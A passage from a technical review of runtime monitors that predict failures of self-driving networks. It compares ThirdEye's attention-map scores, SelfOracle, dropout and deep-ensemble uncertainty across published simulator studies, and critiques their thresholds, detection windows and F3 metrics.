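The explanation for the average-intensity score seems to predict a change in the wrong direction. Stocco and colleagues expect normal maps to have high values concentrated in a few places, and maps before a failure to have lower, more scattered values. The average should then fall as the car gets into trouble, and their introduction does describe the monitor as responding to a decrease. But ThirdEye raises an alarm only when the score rises above the 95th percentile of normal scores. In its better version, this score warned of 89% of failures, so the average must have been unusually high before most of them.

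The toolkit's default settings offer one possible explanation. tf_keras_vis takes the absolute value of each derivative, keeps only the strongest colour channel at each pixel, and then normalises the map. Suppose that this last step stretches every map so that its faintest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. The effect on a 100-pixel map would be as follows:

| | Raw values | Raw average | Average after normalising |
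|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated map | 10 pixels at 1.0, 90 at 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Scattered, fainter map | 40 pixels at 0.2, 60 at 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The raw average falls slightly, while the normalised average quadruples. Normalising removes the overall strength of the derivatives from the score, which then mainly measures how widely the bright pixels are spread. The team's intuition involved both scattering and fading, but the alarm would then respond only to scattering.

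Stocco and colleagues don't state whether they kept these defaults. If they turned normalisation off, a high average would mean that small changes in many pixels have an unusually large effect on the steering. That could also be a sign of danger, but it is close to the opposite of weak attention. Unless we know why the score rises before a failure, it is hard to predict whether it will rise or fall in a driving network with a different architecture. An alarm for unusually low scores as well as high ones would be a sensible precaution, though it would produce more false alarms.

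### Snow, thin fog and damaged networks

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 71 simulated laps with 349 failures. DAVE-2 drove all of them in the Udacity simulator. The laps fall into three sets:

- Extreme conditions: 21 laps from the SelfOracle experiments, in the seven changed conditions used there. The sky and the light change as well as the weather.
- Moderate conditions: 30 new laps with rain, snow or fog, each at ten intensities from 10% to 100%. The sky stays sunny, so only the weather effect itself differs from training.
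- Mutants: 20 laps in ordinary sunshine, driven by versions of DAVE-2 with deliberately injected training faults.

The mutants come from mutation testing, which software engineers traditionally use to judge a set of tests. They make small deliberate changes to a program and see whether the tests detect them. DeepCrime, a tool by Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, applies the same idea to neural networks, with changes modelled on developers' real mistakes. For example, it can corrupt the labels in the training data or choose a poor learning rate, and then train the network as usual.

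The README for ThirdEye's code, *ASE 2022*, lists 18 mutants, although the paper counts 20. Eight have a different activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output. Four have a different dropout rate, three have an added penalty on large weights, two have altered training labels, and one minimises a different error measure. The team discarded mutants that drove badly from the start of the lap.

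Those that remained still drove poorly. They caused 66% of the failures, about 230 in 20 laps, or about 11.5 per lap. The two weather sets together had about 119 failures in 51 laps, or just over two per lap.

The team tested one-second detection windows placed one, two and three seconds before each failure. The normal scores came from three laps driven by the undamaged network in sunshine, and the team set the threshold for an expected false-alarm rate of 5%.

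### High recall, with a doubt about the baseline

The table shows results averaged over the three warning times, with each monitor using the maximum score in a window. The last three columns weight the three sets equally.

| Monitor | Recall, extreme | Recall, moderate | Recall, mutants | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average intensity | 90% | 78% | 100% | 55% | 89% | 83% |
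| ThirdEye, change | 100% | 96% | 100% | 44% | 99% | 85% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 89% | 98% | 100% | 44% | 96% | 85% |
| SelfOracle | 87% | 98% | 74% | 31% | 86% | 57% |

The abstract's claim that ThirdEye "can predict 98% misbehaviours, up to three seconds in advance" refers to the change score, whose recall was still 98% in the earliest window. The score's precision was 44%, so more than half of the alarms counted in the test were false.

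SelfOracle caught failures about as well as ThirdEye in moderate weather and nearly as well in extreme weather. Its recall was much lower on the mutants, so ThirdEye's lead in the average depends heavily on how much weight a developer gives to internal defects.

The simplest ThirdEye score, average intensity, did nearly as well as the other two. On the mutants, average intensity and the change score both caught every failure. Average intensity had a precision of 82%, or about 50 false alarms for 230 failures, while the change score had a precision of 69%, or about 100. The same 5% setting evidently did not produce the same false-alarm rate for every score. Average intensity did worse only in moderate weather, where it missed 22% of the failures.

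The published F3 for SelfOracle on the extreme set looks wrong. It is 33%, but a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% give an F3 of 68%. A copying error seems more likely than an effect of averaging over very uneven weather conditions, which could also lower the figure. The published F3 values for one, two and three seconds are 33%, 32% and 33% whether SelfOracle used the maximum or the mean, even though its precision and recall differ between the two.

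If 0.68 is right, the change score's lead in F3 on the extreme set shrinks from the reported 142% to about 18%. SelfOracle's average F3 rises from 57% to about 69%, compared with 85% for ThirdEye. ThirdEye still scores higher in this test, but SelfOracle did better when Grewal and colleagues later compared the two.

Using the mean instead of the maximum made every monitor worse. The F3 of the change score fell from 85% to 61%, and that of average intensity from 83% to 47%. Stocco and colleagues could not have predicted this, because the maximum reacts to a single spike, which helps recall, but normal laps also contain spikes, so the threshold has to be higher.

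The results for the mean also give a clue about the change score's formula. Over a window of k frames, signed changes cancel until only the two ends matter:

mean of D = (A_t − A_{t−k}) / k

If average intensity just fluctuated, it would end a window higher than it started only about half the time, so recall could hardly exceed 50%. On the mutants, recall was 99% one second before failure and 67% three seconds before. Either average intensity climbed steadily before most failures, or the program used absolute changes after all.

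### Why mutants favour a monitor that looks inside

As long as a mutant stays in its lane, SelfOracle detects nothing unusual in the camera images. The fault is in the network's weights, which affect the attention map directly.

In one example, a mutant drives straight off the road at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's change score spikes above its threshold a few seconds beforehand. SelfOracle's reconstruction error passes its threshold only once the car has left the track, when the camera shows a scene absent from the training images.

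SelfOracle can still catch some of these failures because the view becomes less familiar as the car drifts towards the edge of the road. Its recall on the mutants was 97% in the window one second before failure, 70% at two seconds and 54% at three. The change score's recall was 99% or 100% in all three windows. For a defective network, the main advantage of using attention maps was therefore an earlier warning.

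ThirdEye's recall may be steady only because it warns constantly when it monitors mutants. Stocco and colleagues suggest that mutants always have high internal uncertainty. If so, their attention maps may always look abnormal too, and a monitor calibrated on the undamaged network may be detecting only that the network is different.

The test may not have been able to expose this. The team writes that it measured false alarms on "nominal simulations", which seems to mean the sunny laps of the undamaged network. If so, a permanent alarm during a mutant's lap would not have lowered precision. However, the same paper also describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions, so this is uncertain. The example of the missed bend is evidence against a permanent alarm, since the score rises shortly before the failure, but it is a single example.

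A permanent alarm would be reasonable for a car that leaves the road eleven times a lap, but that car's failures are obvious without a monitor. It is harder to detect a defect that matters only in one kind of bend when the network otherwise drives well for weeks. To test for that, researchers would need mutants that rarely fail, and would have to count false alarms while those mutants drive safely. They would also need more than one driving network and more than one simulator. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that a different method of making the attention maps could change the results.

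### An earlier monitor that learned from whole maps

A designer can train a second network to find the patterns in attention maps that go with errors, instead of reducing each map to a number with a fixed formula. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang did this three years before ThirdEye, in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). In this literature, "saliency map" is another name for an attention map.

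They trained the driving network PilotNet, essentially DAVE-2 under another name, on 54,000 frames from one front camera. They made the maps with VisualBackProp, which doesn't use gradients. It averages the features in each layer of the network, then works back from the deepest layer to the image, enlarging each result and multiplying it by the average for the layer before.

The second network had the same architecture as PilotNet. It received a map and learned to predict PilotNet's steering error:

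error = steering-wheel angle predicted by PilotNet − reference angle

A well-trained driving network makes few large errors to learn from, so Mohseni and colleagues used a weakly trained one to produce the maps. The second network learned only after they copied PilotNet's image-processing layers into it, perhaps because a map contains less information than the original image.

They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured how many unsafe cases the second network identified. For comparison, they trained another version on the camera images themselves:

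| Steering-wheel angle | Unsafe cases found from maps | Unsafe cases found from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on straight roads and gentle curves, and made no difference on the sharpest turns. PilotNet had no route information, so at a junction it had no way to determine which way the driver intended to go. The second network could therefore predict a large error just by recognising a junction, which a camera image shows as well as a map does. This may be why the two versions scored the same on those turns.

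Mohseni and colleagues published no false-alarm rate with these figures. A network that predicted a large error in every frame would catch every unsafe case, so the version trained on maps may have done better partly by predicting large errors more often. The test also used recorded frames, so a five-degree error never changed the car's path. The researchers call the results preliminary and planned to add rain, fog and more training data. Another limitation is that they relied on a weakly trained network. A better-trained one makes different mistakes, and the second network would have had few examples of those to learn from.

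## Deep ensembles and dropout: warning when predictions disagree

A monitor can also estimate uncertainty by comparing several steering predictions for the same camera image, and raise an alarm when they are far apart. The two usual ways to get these predictions are Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

### One network with random units switched off

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. The network then gives a slightly different answer each time it runs on the same image. After T runs with predictions y₁ to y_T, the average and the variance are

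ȳ = (1/T) · Σ yₜ

variance = (1/T) · Σ yₜ² − ȳ² + 1/τ

The constant 1/τ represents the assumed noise in the data. It is the same for every image, so it cannot help a monitor tell one frame from another. Grewal and colleagues use only the variance of the predictions.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to approximating a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible weights instead of settling on one set, and each run with dropout is roughly a draw from that range. They trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict values far outside the data. With dropout off, a network confidently predicted an implausible value. The prediction was still implausible with dropout on, but it varied widely between runs. That spread would be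 enough for a monitor, which only has to recognise unreliable predictions.

The spread of the predictions depends on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function, Gal and Ghahramani drew a band of eight standard deviations instead of two so that readers could see it. A threshold fitted to one driving network is therefore unlikely to suit another.

The designer also chooses the dropout rate, and the spread depends on that choice. Take a single layer that adds up its inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ, and drop each input with probability q. The variance of the output is

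q(1 − q) · Σ (wᵢxᵢ)²

In a simple network, dropout predictions disagree more when the inputs produce a strong response, whether or not the network saw many similar images in training. The relationship is more complicated in a deep network, but there too disagreement may not show that an image is unfamiliar. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object that any sensible approximation to Bayesian uncertainty has to depend on the training data, so a dropout rate chosen without regard to the data is hard to justify in Bayesian terms. They find it more natural to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights, which led them to try averaging networks that don't share weights.

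### Several networks trained from different random starts

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture and training data, each trained from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. They also tried giving each network its own random sample of the data, but this made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

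In their version, each network has two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ² that estimates the noise in the answer. Training minimises

(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the correct answer. A large σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds a penalty of its own, so the network does best when σ² matches the size of its usual errors. The ensemble's prediction μ* is the average of the M predictions, and its variance is

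σ*² = (1/M) · Σ σₘ² + [(1/M) · Σ μₘ² − μ*²]

The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, which corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their predictions, which corresponds to epistemic uncertainty.

Grewal and colleagues trained their copies of DAVE-2 to minimise the squared steering error, and each copy outputs only an angle. Their uncertainty score therefore measures how much the copies disagree but leaves out the variance that each copy could have learned to predict. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this simplification on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and found it inferior to learning the variance as well. Omitting the learned variance may make little difference to a monitor if most failures come from unfamiliar scenes, but detecting some failures does depend on it.

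### Five steering predictions, twice

Suppose that an ensemble of five DAVE-2 copies processes two images. The numbers are invented:

| | Predicted steering angles | Average | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny bend | 4.8°, 4.9°, 5.0°, 5.1°, 5.2° | 5.0° | 0.02 | 0.14° |
| Same bend in snow | −6°, 1°, 5°, 9°, 16° | 5.0° | 54.8 | 7.4° |

For the snowy bend, the differences from the average are −11, −4, 0, 4 and 11. Their squares add up to 274, and dividing by five gives a variance of 54.8. If the variance on normal laps almost never exceeds 1, the monitor raises an alarm in the snow but not in the sun. The average is 5.0° in both cases, so a car that steered by the average would turn the wheel by the same amount, and only the spread of the predictions distinguishes the two.

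Five predictions give a rough estimate of the variance. If the predictions of M copies come from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance, or about 71% for five copies and 20% for fifty. An error of that size hardly matters when distinguishing 0.02 from 54.8, but it could matter in light rain, where the true variance may be close to the threshold.

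### Why unfamiliar scenes cause disagreement

Training brings every copy's predictions closer to the human driver's steering on the training images. On images unlike those, the copies predict different steering angles because they started with different weights and training did not make them agree. Training them on such images as well reduces the disagreement, as should happen with epistemic uncertainty.

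Copies of a network can agree closely about a noisy scene, even when the right answer is unclear. With enough examples, every copy trained on squared error learns the average of the answers that humans gave, however much those answers varied.

Suppose, for example, that human drivers steered 10° left at a fork in the road half the time and 10° right the other half, and that the network has no information about the route. A prediction of 10° left has an average squared error of (0² + 20²)/2 = 200, while a prediction of 0° has an average of 100. All five copies therefore learn to drive straight at the point where the roads divide, and the variance of their predictions is close to zero. The full version of a deep ensemble would still give a warning, because each network would learn a σ² of about 100.

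### When all the copies are wrong together

The variance measures only the errors that differ from copy to copy. The prediction of copy m can be written as

yₘ = correct angle + b + eₘ

where b is an error that all the copies share and eₘ is the copy's own. The shared error moves every prediction by the same amount and drops out of the variance. If the correct angle for the sunny bend were 15° instead of 5°, the variance would still be 0.02 and the car would leave the road without an alarm.

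The copies are likely to make the same errors because they have so much in common. They may all have learned from the same wrong labels, or rely on the same coincidence in the training data, such as a strip of grass that always runs beside the road. They also lack the same information. Copies of DAVE-2, for example, steer from the image alone, so they would agree on the usual angle for a bend even if the car were going too fast to take it.

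Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite an earlier result by Breiman that bounds the error of a random forest, a collection of decision trees, by a combination of how accurate the trees are and how strongly they are correlated. Members of an ensemble should therefore be both accurate and different from one another, which is hard to achieve with a single architecture and a single dataset. Adding more networks does not help much, because they can still share the same mistakes.

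### The 2024 test: 63 dropout settings and 30 ensembles

Grewal and colleagues presented the most direct comparison of the two methods at a software-testing conference in May 2024. They used the recorded laps on which Stocco and colleagues had tested ThirdEye, which cover extreme weather, moderate weather and mutants. They counted 265 failures in them, fewer than the 349 in the ThirdEye paper.

The dropout version of DAVE-2 had a dropout layer between its layers and was tested at seven rates from 0.05 to 0.35, each with 2 to 128 runs per image. Networks with rates above 0.40 could not finish a lap. The 30 ensembles had 2 to 120 members each, drawn from 138 trained networks. Only networks that could drive several laps of each track in sunshine without leaving the road or crashing were kept.

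To set a threshold, they took the highest variance in each one-second window of the sunny laps and fitted a Gamma distribution to these values. They tried confidence levels of 0.95, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999. If the Gamma curve were exact, the lowest level would produce a false alarm about every 20 seconds and the highest about once in 28 hours. A few sunny laps don't contain enough windows to check the higher levels, so those thresholds rely on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

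The best dropout settings all used the lowest rate, 0.05, with 32, 64 or 128 runs and a confidence level of 0.99. Grewal and colleagues report results for ensembles of 5, 10 and 50 networks at 0.999. The table shows averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before failure:

| Monitor | F3, extreme weather | F3, moderate weather | F3, mutants | Precision, all sets | Recall, all sets | F3, all sets |
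|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71% | 67% | 90% | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87% | 89% | 93% | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87% | 93% | 95% | 79% | 96% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 94% | 94% |

The ensembles also beat SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which Grewal and colleagues scored again on the same recordings.

Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised many more false alarms. Doubling the number of runs from 64 to 128 raised the F3 score only from 73% to 74%. If noisy estimates of the variance had caused the low precision, more runs should have improved it. The variance itself therefore seems to be a poorer signal with dropout than with ensembles, perhaps because it also reflects how strongly an image activates the network.

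The fifty-network ensemble leads overall only because of the extreme weather set, where its precision was 100%, compared with 42% for the two smaller ensembles. On the other two sets, ten networks did slightly better than fifty. The abstract's claim that deep ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms" doesn't fit the smaller ensembles on the extreme set, where 42% precision means about 14 false alarms for every 10 correct warnings.

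The actual number of false alarms may have been small, though. In moderate weather, the fifty-network ensemble's precision falls from 100% in the windows one and two seconds before failure to 72% at three seconds. A monitor with no false alarms on the sunny laps should have a precision of 100% whenever it catches anything. The drop makes sense if Grewal and colleagues calculated precision lap by lap and counted it as zero where the monitor caught nothing. With only a couple of failures on a typical lap in bad weather, three false alarms on a sunny lap would then lower precision to about 40%.

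The best settings also look better than they are, because Grewal and colleagues compared dozens of settings and several thresholds on the 265 failures, then reported the best results on those same failures. A developer who has to choose a threshold before seeing any failures might do worse. This affects dropout more than the ensembles, because dropout got worse at confidence levels above 0.99, while the ensembles did well at all five levels.

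### Fewer warnings at three seconds

All the uncertainty monitors did worse when the warning had to come earlier:

| Monitor | F3, one second before failure | Two seconds | Three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 94% | 85% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% |

The ensembles' decline comes entirely from moderate weather and the mutants. In moderate weather, the fifty-network ensemble caught every failure at one and two seconds but only 70% at three. In extreme weather, all three ensembles caught every failure in all three windows.

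That perfect record may have little to do with predicting when the car will fail. In snow at night, the copies may disagree for the whole drive. As in ThirdEye's test on the mutants, counting false alarms on sunny laps would not reveal such a constant alarm. In moderate weather, the scene is closer to the training images, and the later warnings suggest that the copies start to disagree only when the car is already getting into trouble.

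### Whose uncertainty was it?

On the mutant laps, a network with a deliberate training fault drove the failing car. Grewal and colleagues write that uncertainty scores come from the internals of the network under test. They take dropout's results on the mutants as evidence that it measures a model's internal uncertainty well, but their set-up suggests a different explanation.

The uncertainty scores on the mutant laps almost certainly come from healthy networks processing images recorded while a faulty network drove, though Grewal and colleagues do not say so explicitly. The laps are recordings from the ThirdEye experiments. To measure uncertainty, the team had to train new copies of DAVE-2, and they kept only those that drove without failing. They describe no ensemble of mutants and no mutant with added dropout layers. They also report about 15.7 million uncertainty scores for 380,717 images,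 or roughly 41 per image, as expected from running many monitors over the same recordings.

These healthy copies had no information about the fault, so they could disagree only when the camera image became difficult for them, for example because the mutant had drifted towards the edge of the road. This explanation fits the drop in the fifty-network ensemble's recall of mutant failures, from 100% at one second to 97% at two and 81% at three. The test therefore shows that disagreement among good networks can reveal that a car is in an unusual position, but not that a badly trained network has high uncertainty of its own.

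In a real car, the ensemble's copies would come from the same training process as the driving network and could have the same fault. Five copies trained on the same corrupted labels might all predict the same wrong angle. Other faults, such as a bad learning rate, might make the copies disagree all the time. Researchers could test this by training five copies of each of the 20 mutants, a total of 100 networks, which is fewer than Grewal and colleagues trained for their ensembles.

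A monitor could also compare the car's steering with the average prediction of healthy copies, which the variance does not measure. Suppose a mutant steers at 0° into a right-hand bend while five healthy copies all predict about 15°. The variance of their predictions is tiny, so a monitor based on it gives no warning, but the comparison would immediately show a difference of about 15°. This monitor would still need copies without the fault, and a developer who knew how to train those would probably use them to drive the car instead.

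The weather tests have the same separation, because the recorded laps came from an older DAVE-2 and the uncertainty came from the new copies. It matters less there because the old and new networks both learned from sunny images, so snow is likely to be difficult for both.

### Milliseconds and gigabytes

Grewal and colleagues timed the monitors on 11,031 images from two normal laps, using a desktop processor with eight cores and no graphics card:

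| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 ms |

Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles, which would be about 260 milliseconds per image if they mean the ensemble of five. At ten frames a second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds per image, so every method except ThirdEye would have kept up on this computer.

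A single dropout run takes about as long as running one member of an ensemble. Dropout with 32 runs took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per run, and the ensemble of five took 0.5 milliseconds per network. The small ensemble is faster only because it needs fewer predictions. Gal and Ghahramani point out that, with enough hardware, dropout runs can be done in parallel and take no longer than a single run. On the eight-core processor, however, 128 runs took more than three times as long as 32.

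Dropout used 635 megabytes of memory in its best setting, compared with 1.37 gigabytes for an ensemble of fifty networks. Each network takes up about 4.7 megabytes, or 235 megabytes for all fifty, so the surrounding software used most of the memory in both cases. Grewal and colleagues also measured 7.3 gigabytes for ThirdEye and 27.6 gigabytes for SelfOracle. SelfOracle's autoencoder is a small network, so its figure probably reflects how the test program stored the images more than what the monitor would need in a car.

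An ensemble of models as large as Alpamayo would take a lot of memory, and the developers would also have to train each copy separately. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a planning network, cites the extra training as a drawback of using ensembles to detect unfamiliar conditions. Dropout needs only one copy, but it multiplies the running time.

Dropout needs less computation than an ensemble, but it seems to give a weaker signal in other set-ups too. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses uncertainty to weight a model's errors on recorded data, so that the result better predicts how well the model will drive. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation with driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80, although dropout remained more efficient for larger models. A planner that generates many candidate paths may need neither method, since one network supplies all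 the predictions. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) raised a driving score by 1.7% with a simple rule based on the spread of such paths. However, some of that spread may come from equally safe options, such as passing an obstacle on either side.

### Dropout in simulated traffic

DAVE-2 drives alone on the Udacity track, so the 2024 test provides no evidence about collisions with other road users. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues tested dropout uncertainty in simulated traffic. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg, trained driving agents by reinforcement learning in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One network of about 780,000 parameters controlled up to 32 agents in each scene.

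These agents have no cameras, so the network receives exact numbers for each agent's own speed, heading and goal, the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and the shape of the road. Snow, glare and darkness don't affect these inputs, and the network can't mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post. Its uncertainty is about what to do in traffic, whereas DAVE-2's also includes whether the network can detect the road.

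The network has two outputs. One gives probabilities for 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, and the other gives a value that estimates how well the situation will turn out. Marvi and colleagues run it five times with dropout and add two measures of disagreement. The first is the standard deviation of the five values. The second compares the action probabilities πₖ from the five runs:

H[average of πₖ] − average of H[πₖ]

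H is the entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. If all five runs give left and right a 50% chance each, both terms are 0.69 and the difference is zero. If some runs give left a 100% chance and others give right a 100% chance, the second term is zero and the difference is positive. The difference therefore measures how much the runs disagree, excluding any uncertainty they share.

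A drawback of adding the two measures is that their relative weight could change if the developers changed the rewards. With five runs, the second measure can never exceed log 5, or about 1.61, while the size of the first depends on the scale of the rewards.

During training, half of the agents earned a reward for increasing the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, while the other half learned to drive safely among them. Agents trained this way reached their goal without a collision in 99.41% of cases on new Waymo maps, compared with 99.29% for ordinary self-play, in which agents learn by driving among copies of themselves. But their overall collision rate was higher, at 2.25% compared with 1.92%.

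When Marvi and colleagues added dropout to ordinary self-play without the special reward, the driving success rate fell from 99.29% to 98.50%. Besides taking time to run, an uncertainty monitor based on dropout can therefore make the driving worse, because the developers have to train the driving network to work with dropout.

Marvi and colleagues then sorted about 113,000 drives by individual agents into ten equal groups according to their uncertainty. The share of drives that ended in a collision, an exit from the road or a failure to finish rose with each group, from 1.01% in the least uncertain to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

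The same signal would work much less well as an alarm. About 85% of drives in the most uncertain tenth did not fail. The overall failure rates for these agents add up to about 3.6%, so an alarm for that tenth would catch roughly 40% of the failures. Marvi and colleagues also measured uncertainty over whole drives and give no lead time, so their result shows that uncertain drives are more dangerous, but not that uncertainty rises soon enough for the car to react.

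They also converted uncertainty into a probability of failure, using a curve fitted to 1,000 training maps. On new maps, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed failure rates by an average of 1.4 percentage points. A program that predicted the overall failure rate for every drive would do as well or better on this measure without giving any useful warning, so the large difference between the ten groups is better evidence that the uncertainty is informative.

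The curve and the groups both come from Waymo scenes. Marvi and colleagues also tested the agents' driving on two other datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, but didn't report how uncertainty compared with failures on them. On Argoverse 2, the off-road rate was 27%, mostly because the dataset doesn't mark road edges and the substitute they used counts some legal turns as leaving the road. A curve fitted to Waymo would probably predict far too few failures on Argoverse 2, even if the uncertainty still ranked the drives correctly.

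## One set of simulated failures, two opposite rankings

Researchers have compared SelfOracle and ThirdEye twice on the same recorded laps, with opposite results. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues found that ThirdEye, which scores the driving network's attention maps, clearly beat SelfOracle, which scores the camera image. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues used both as baselines for their uncertainty monitors, and SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye. Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella worked on both studies.

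The table gives F3 scores for SelfOracle and for ThirdEye's change score:

| | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80% | 33% (68%) | 66% | 92% |
| Moderate weather | 80% | 69% | 47% | 76% |
| Mutants | 96% | 69% | 84% | 57% |
| Average | 85% | 57% (69%) | 66% | 75% |

The figures in brackets correct the printed 33%, which is probably a copying error. With this correction, SelfOracle's gain in extreme weather falls from 59 points to 24, and ThirdEye's lead in 2022 falls from 28 points to 16.

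The 2022 difference was statistically significant, with a large effect size. But a significance test only accounts for chance variation under one set of scoring rules, and the ranking reversed under different rules.

ThirdEye led by 27 points on the mutants (the driving networks with deliberate training faults) in both studies, so the overall ranking depends on how much the mutants count. Both teams weight the three sets equally, although the mutants caused 66% of the failures in 2022. Grewal and colleagues don't state how many of their failures came from each set. If the mutants' share was still 66% and the two kinds of weather split the rest evenly, weighting the 2024 scores by failures would put ThirdEye ahead again, at about 75% to 66%. The two monitors would tie if the mutants caused about half of the failures.

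### What changed between the two tests

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 349 | 265 |
| Detection window | 15 frames | One second at the recording's own frame rate |
| Confidence levels tried | 95% | Five levels from 95% to 99.999% |
| Level used for ThirdEye | 95% | 95% |
| Level used for SelfOracle | 95% | 99% |

Stocco and colleagues describe their window as one second of simulation. Grewal and colleagues say the earlier work used a fixed 15 frames, even though the three sets came from different machines with different frame rates.

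How long 15 frames last depends on the machine. The original SelfOracle study's timings imply about 12 frames a second. At that rate, 15 frames last 1.25 seconds, and the window labelled "three seconds" runs from 3.75 to 2.5 seconds before the failure. At 30 frames a second, the same window would run from 1.5 to 1 second before the failure, which is an easier test.

The window length also affects the threshold. Both teams set it from the highest score in each window of normal laps. A longer window is more likely to contain a spike, so it tends to produce a higher threshold. It also divides a normal lap into fewer windows, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm. Changing the window length can change recall and precision even if the monitor's score for every frame stays the same.

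It isn't clear which sets got the new windows. Grewal and colleagues write in their description of the method that they calculated the frame rate for all three sets. But in their discussion they mention the change only for the extreme set, and acknowledge that it altered the results for both older monitors. If only that set got new windows, they can't explain ThirdEye's largest fall, from 80% to 47% in moderate weather.

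### Which explanations fit the numbers

SelfOracle's higher threshold explains part of its improvement. Raising a threshold on the same scores removes false alarms but may also lose some correct warnings. SelfOracle's results fit this pattern. In moderate weather, its precision rose from 23% to 44% and its recall fell from 98% to 84%. On the mutants, its precision rose from 48% to 65% and its recall fell from 74% to 57%.

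In extreme weather, however, precision and recall both rose, with recall going from 87% to 95%. Raising the threshold can't increase recall, so something else must have changed too. The likely explanation is the new windows, which moved the test to a different stretch of time before each failure.

The confidence level stayed at 95%, so it can't explain ThirdEye's decline. The smaller number of failures is also a poor explanation, because removing a failure from a test doesn't turn a correct warning into a miss. In moderate weather, ThirdEye missed about 4% of failures in 2022 and 25% in 2024. Removals alone could cause that increase only if Grewal and colleagues had dropped about 84% of the failures in this set and ThirdEye had caught every dropped failure.

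Fewer failures can, however, lower precision. The size of this effect can be checked by calculating the number of false alarms per failure, R(1 − P)/P, where P is precision and R is recall:

| ThirdEye's false alarms per failure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Moderate weather | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Mutants | 0.4 | 1.3 |

These figures are rough because the published precision and recall are averages. Dropping from 349 failures to 265 would multiply the ratio by about 1.3 if the losses were spread evenly. The ratio actually rose by a factor of 1.7 to about 3, so ThirdEye probably also raised more false alarms on the normal laps, or the team combined the laps differently.

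We can't use the published results to separate the effects of the windows and the missing failures any further. The new windows may themselves have excluded some failures, for example where two were too close together to fit a full window, but Grewal and colleagues don't explain the difference of 84. Both teams released their code and data, so someone could rescore the recordings, changing one rule at a time.

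The 2024 confidence levels were also the ones that worked best on the test failures, and no developer could know in advance which levels those would be. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a library of 19 monitors with tools for tuning and comparing them, notes that the threshold strongly affects a monitor's performance.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that the few studies of threshold selection usually assume that conditions in use will resemble those in training, even though monitors are meant to catch the unexpected. In experiments on image datasets, they test monitors on threats that were unavailable when the threshold was set, and examine whether adding generic threats during tuning makes the monitors more robust. A comparable test for SelfOracle and ThirdEye would choose thresholds using failures in rain, for example, and then score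 the monitors in snow.

### A monitor that always raises the alarm

An F3 score of 80% sounds high, but a monitor that contains no information can reach it. Let p be the share of test windows that precede a failure. A monitor that raises an alarm in every window catches every failure, so its recall is 1, and its precision is p. Its score is

F3 = 10p / (9p + 1)

F1 is less generous to such a monitor:

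| Share of failure windows, p | F1 of constant alarm | F3 of constant alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

If a monitor alarms at random in a share q of windows, its precision is still about p and its recall is q, which gives an F3 of 10pq/(9p + q). This increases with q, so the best random strategy is to alarm all the time.

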